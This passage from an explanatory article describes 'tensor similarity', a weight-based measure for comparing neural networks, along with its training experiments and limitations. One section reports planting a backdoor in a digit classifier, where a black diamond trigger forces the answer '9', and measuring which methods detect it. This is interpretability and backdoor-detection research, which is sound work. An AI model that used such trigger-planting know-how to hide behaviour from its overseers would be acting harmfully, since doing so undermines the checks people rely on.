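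The calculation measures how closely two networks agree in behaviour using only their descriptions, so researchers don't have to run either network or choose probe inputs. Like Carnap's investigator with the robot's construction plan, they can work out from the weights what would otherwise take endless observation.

### What tensor similarity detects during training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the score mainly to follow networks through training. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, starting with 0 to 4 and adding the other digits one at a time. They then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. They also computed the similarity separately for each output. For the output "9", the network from the stage without 9s resembled the early networks, which had not yet been trained on any 9s, and did not resemble the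 networks from stages that included them. CKA on the networks' outputs showed the change much less clearly.

They also planted a backdoor by teaching a network to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. To see which measures noticed, they took the average similarity between networks on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity across it:

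| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best for someone who already knew the trigger. Without that knowledge, tensor similarity gave the clearest signal and indicated which digit was affected.

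In a network that learned modular addition, accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept changing long after the jump, until its frequencies settled near the end of training. In a two-layer language model, tensor similarity separated several phases of training, while other measures distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

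### Where the calculation falls short

The method's main limitation is that it does not apply to most current models, which use other non-linear steps. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that the networks it does apply to can perform comparably, and argue that these networks are useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never become common.

Tensor similarity averages over random inputs rather than realistic ones. Almost every random image looks like static, so two classifiers could agree on every photograph and still get a low score. In a small test with nine kinds of input data, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four inputs was always −10, because much of each network then had no influence on its outputs. Even a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee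 that two networks agree on any particular input, such as a rare trigger.

The full table of coefficients for a deep network is too large to store, so the method works through the layers one at a time and averages equivalent coefficients only within each layer. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ and multiplies those. Both always output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but the layer-by-layer calculation in the paper's appendix gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers have no products in common. Two deep networks can therefore get a low score because they calculate in a different order, even if their outputs are always the same.

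With a single layer, the score has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on the function. It gives the one-unit and two-unit networks for $x_1x_2$ a similarity of 1, although they compute the product by different steps. To compare the steps, researchers have to apply the score to corresponding parts of the two networks, so they again have to decide which parts correspond.
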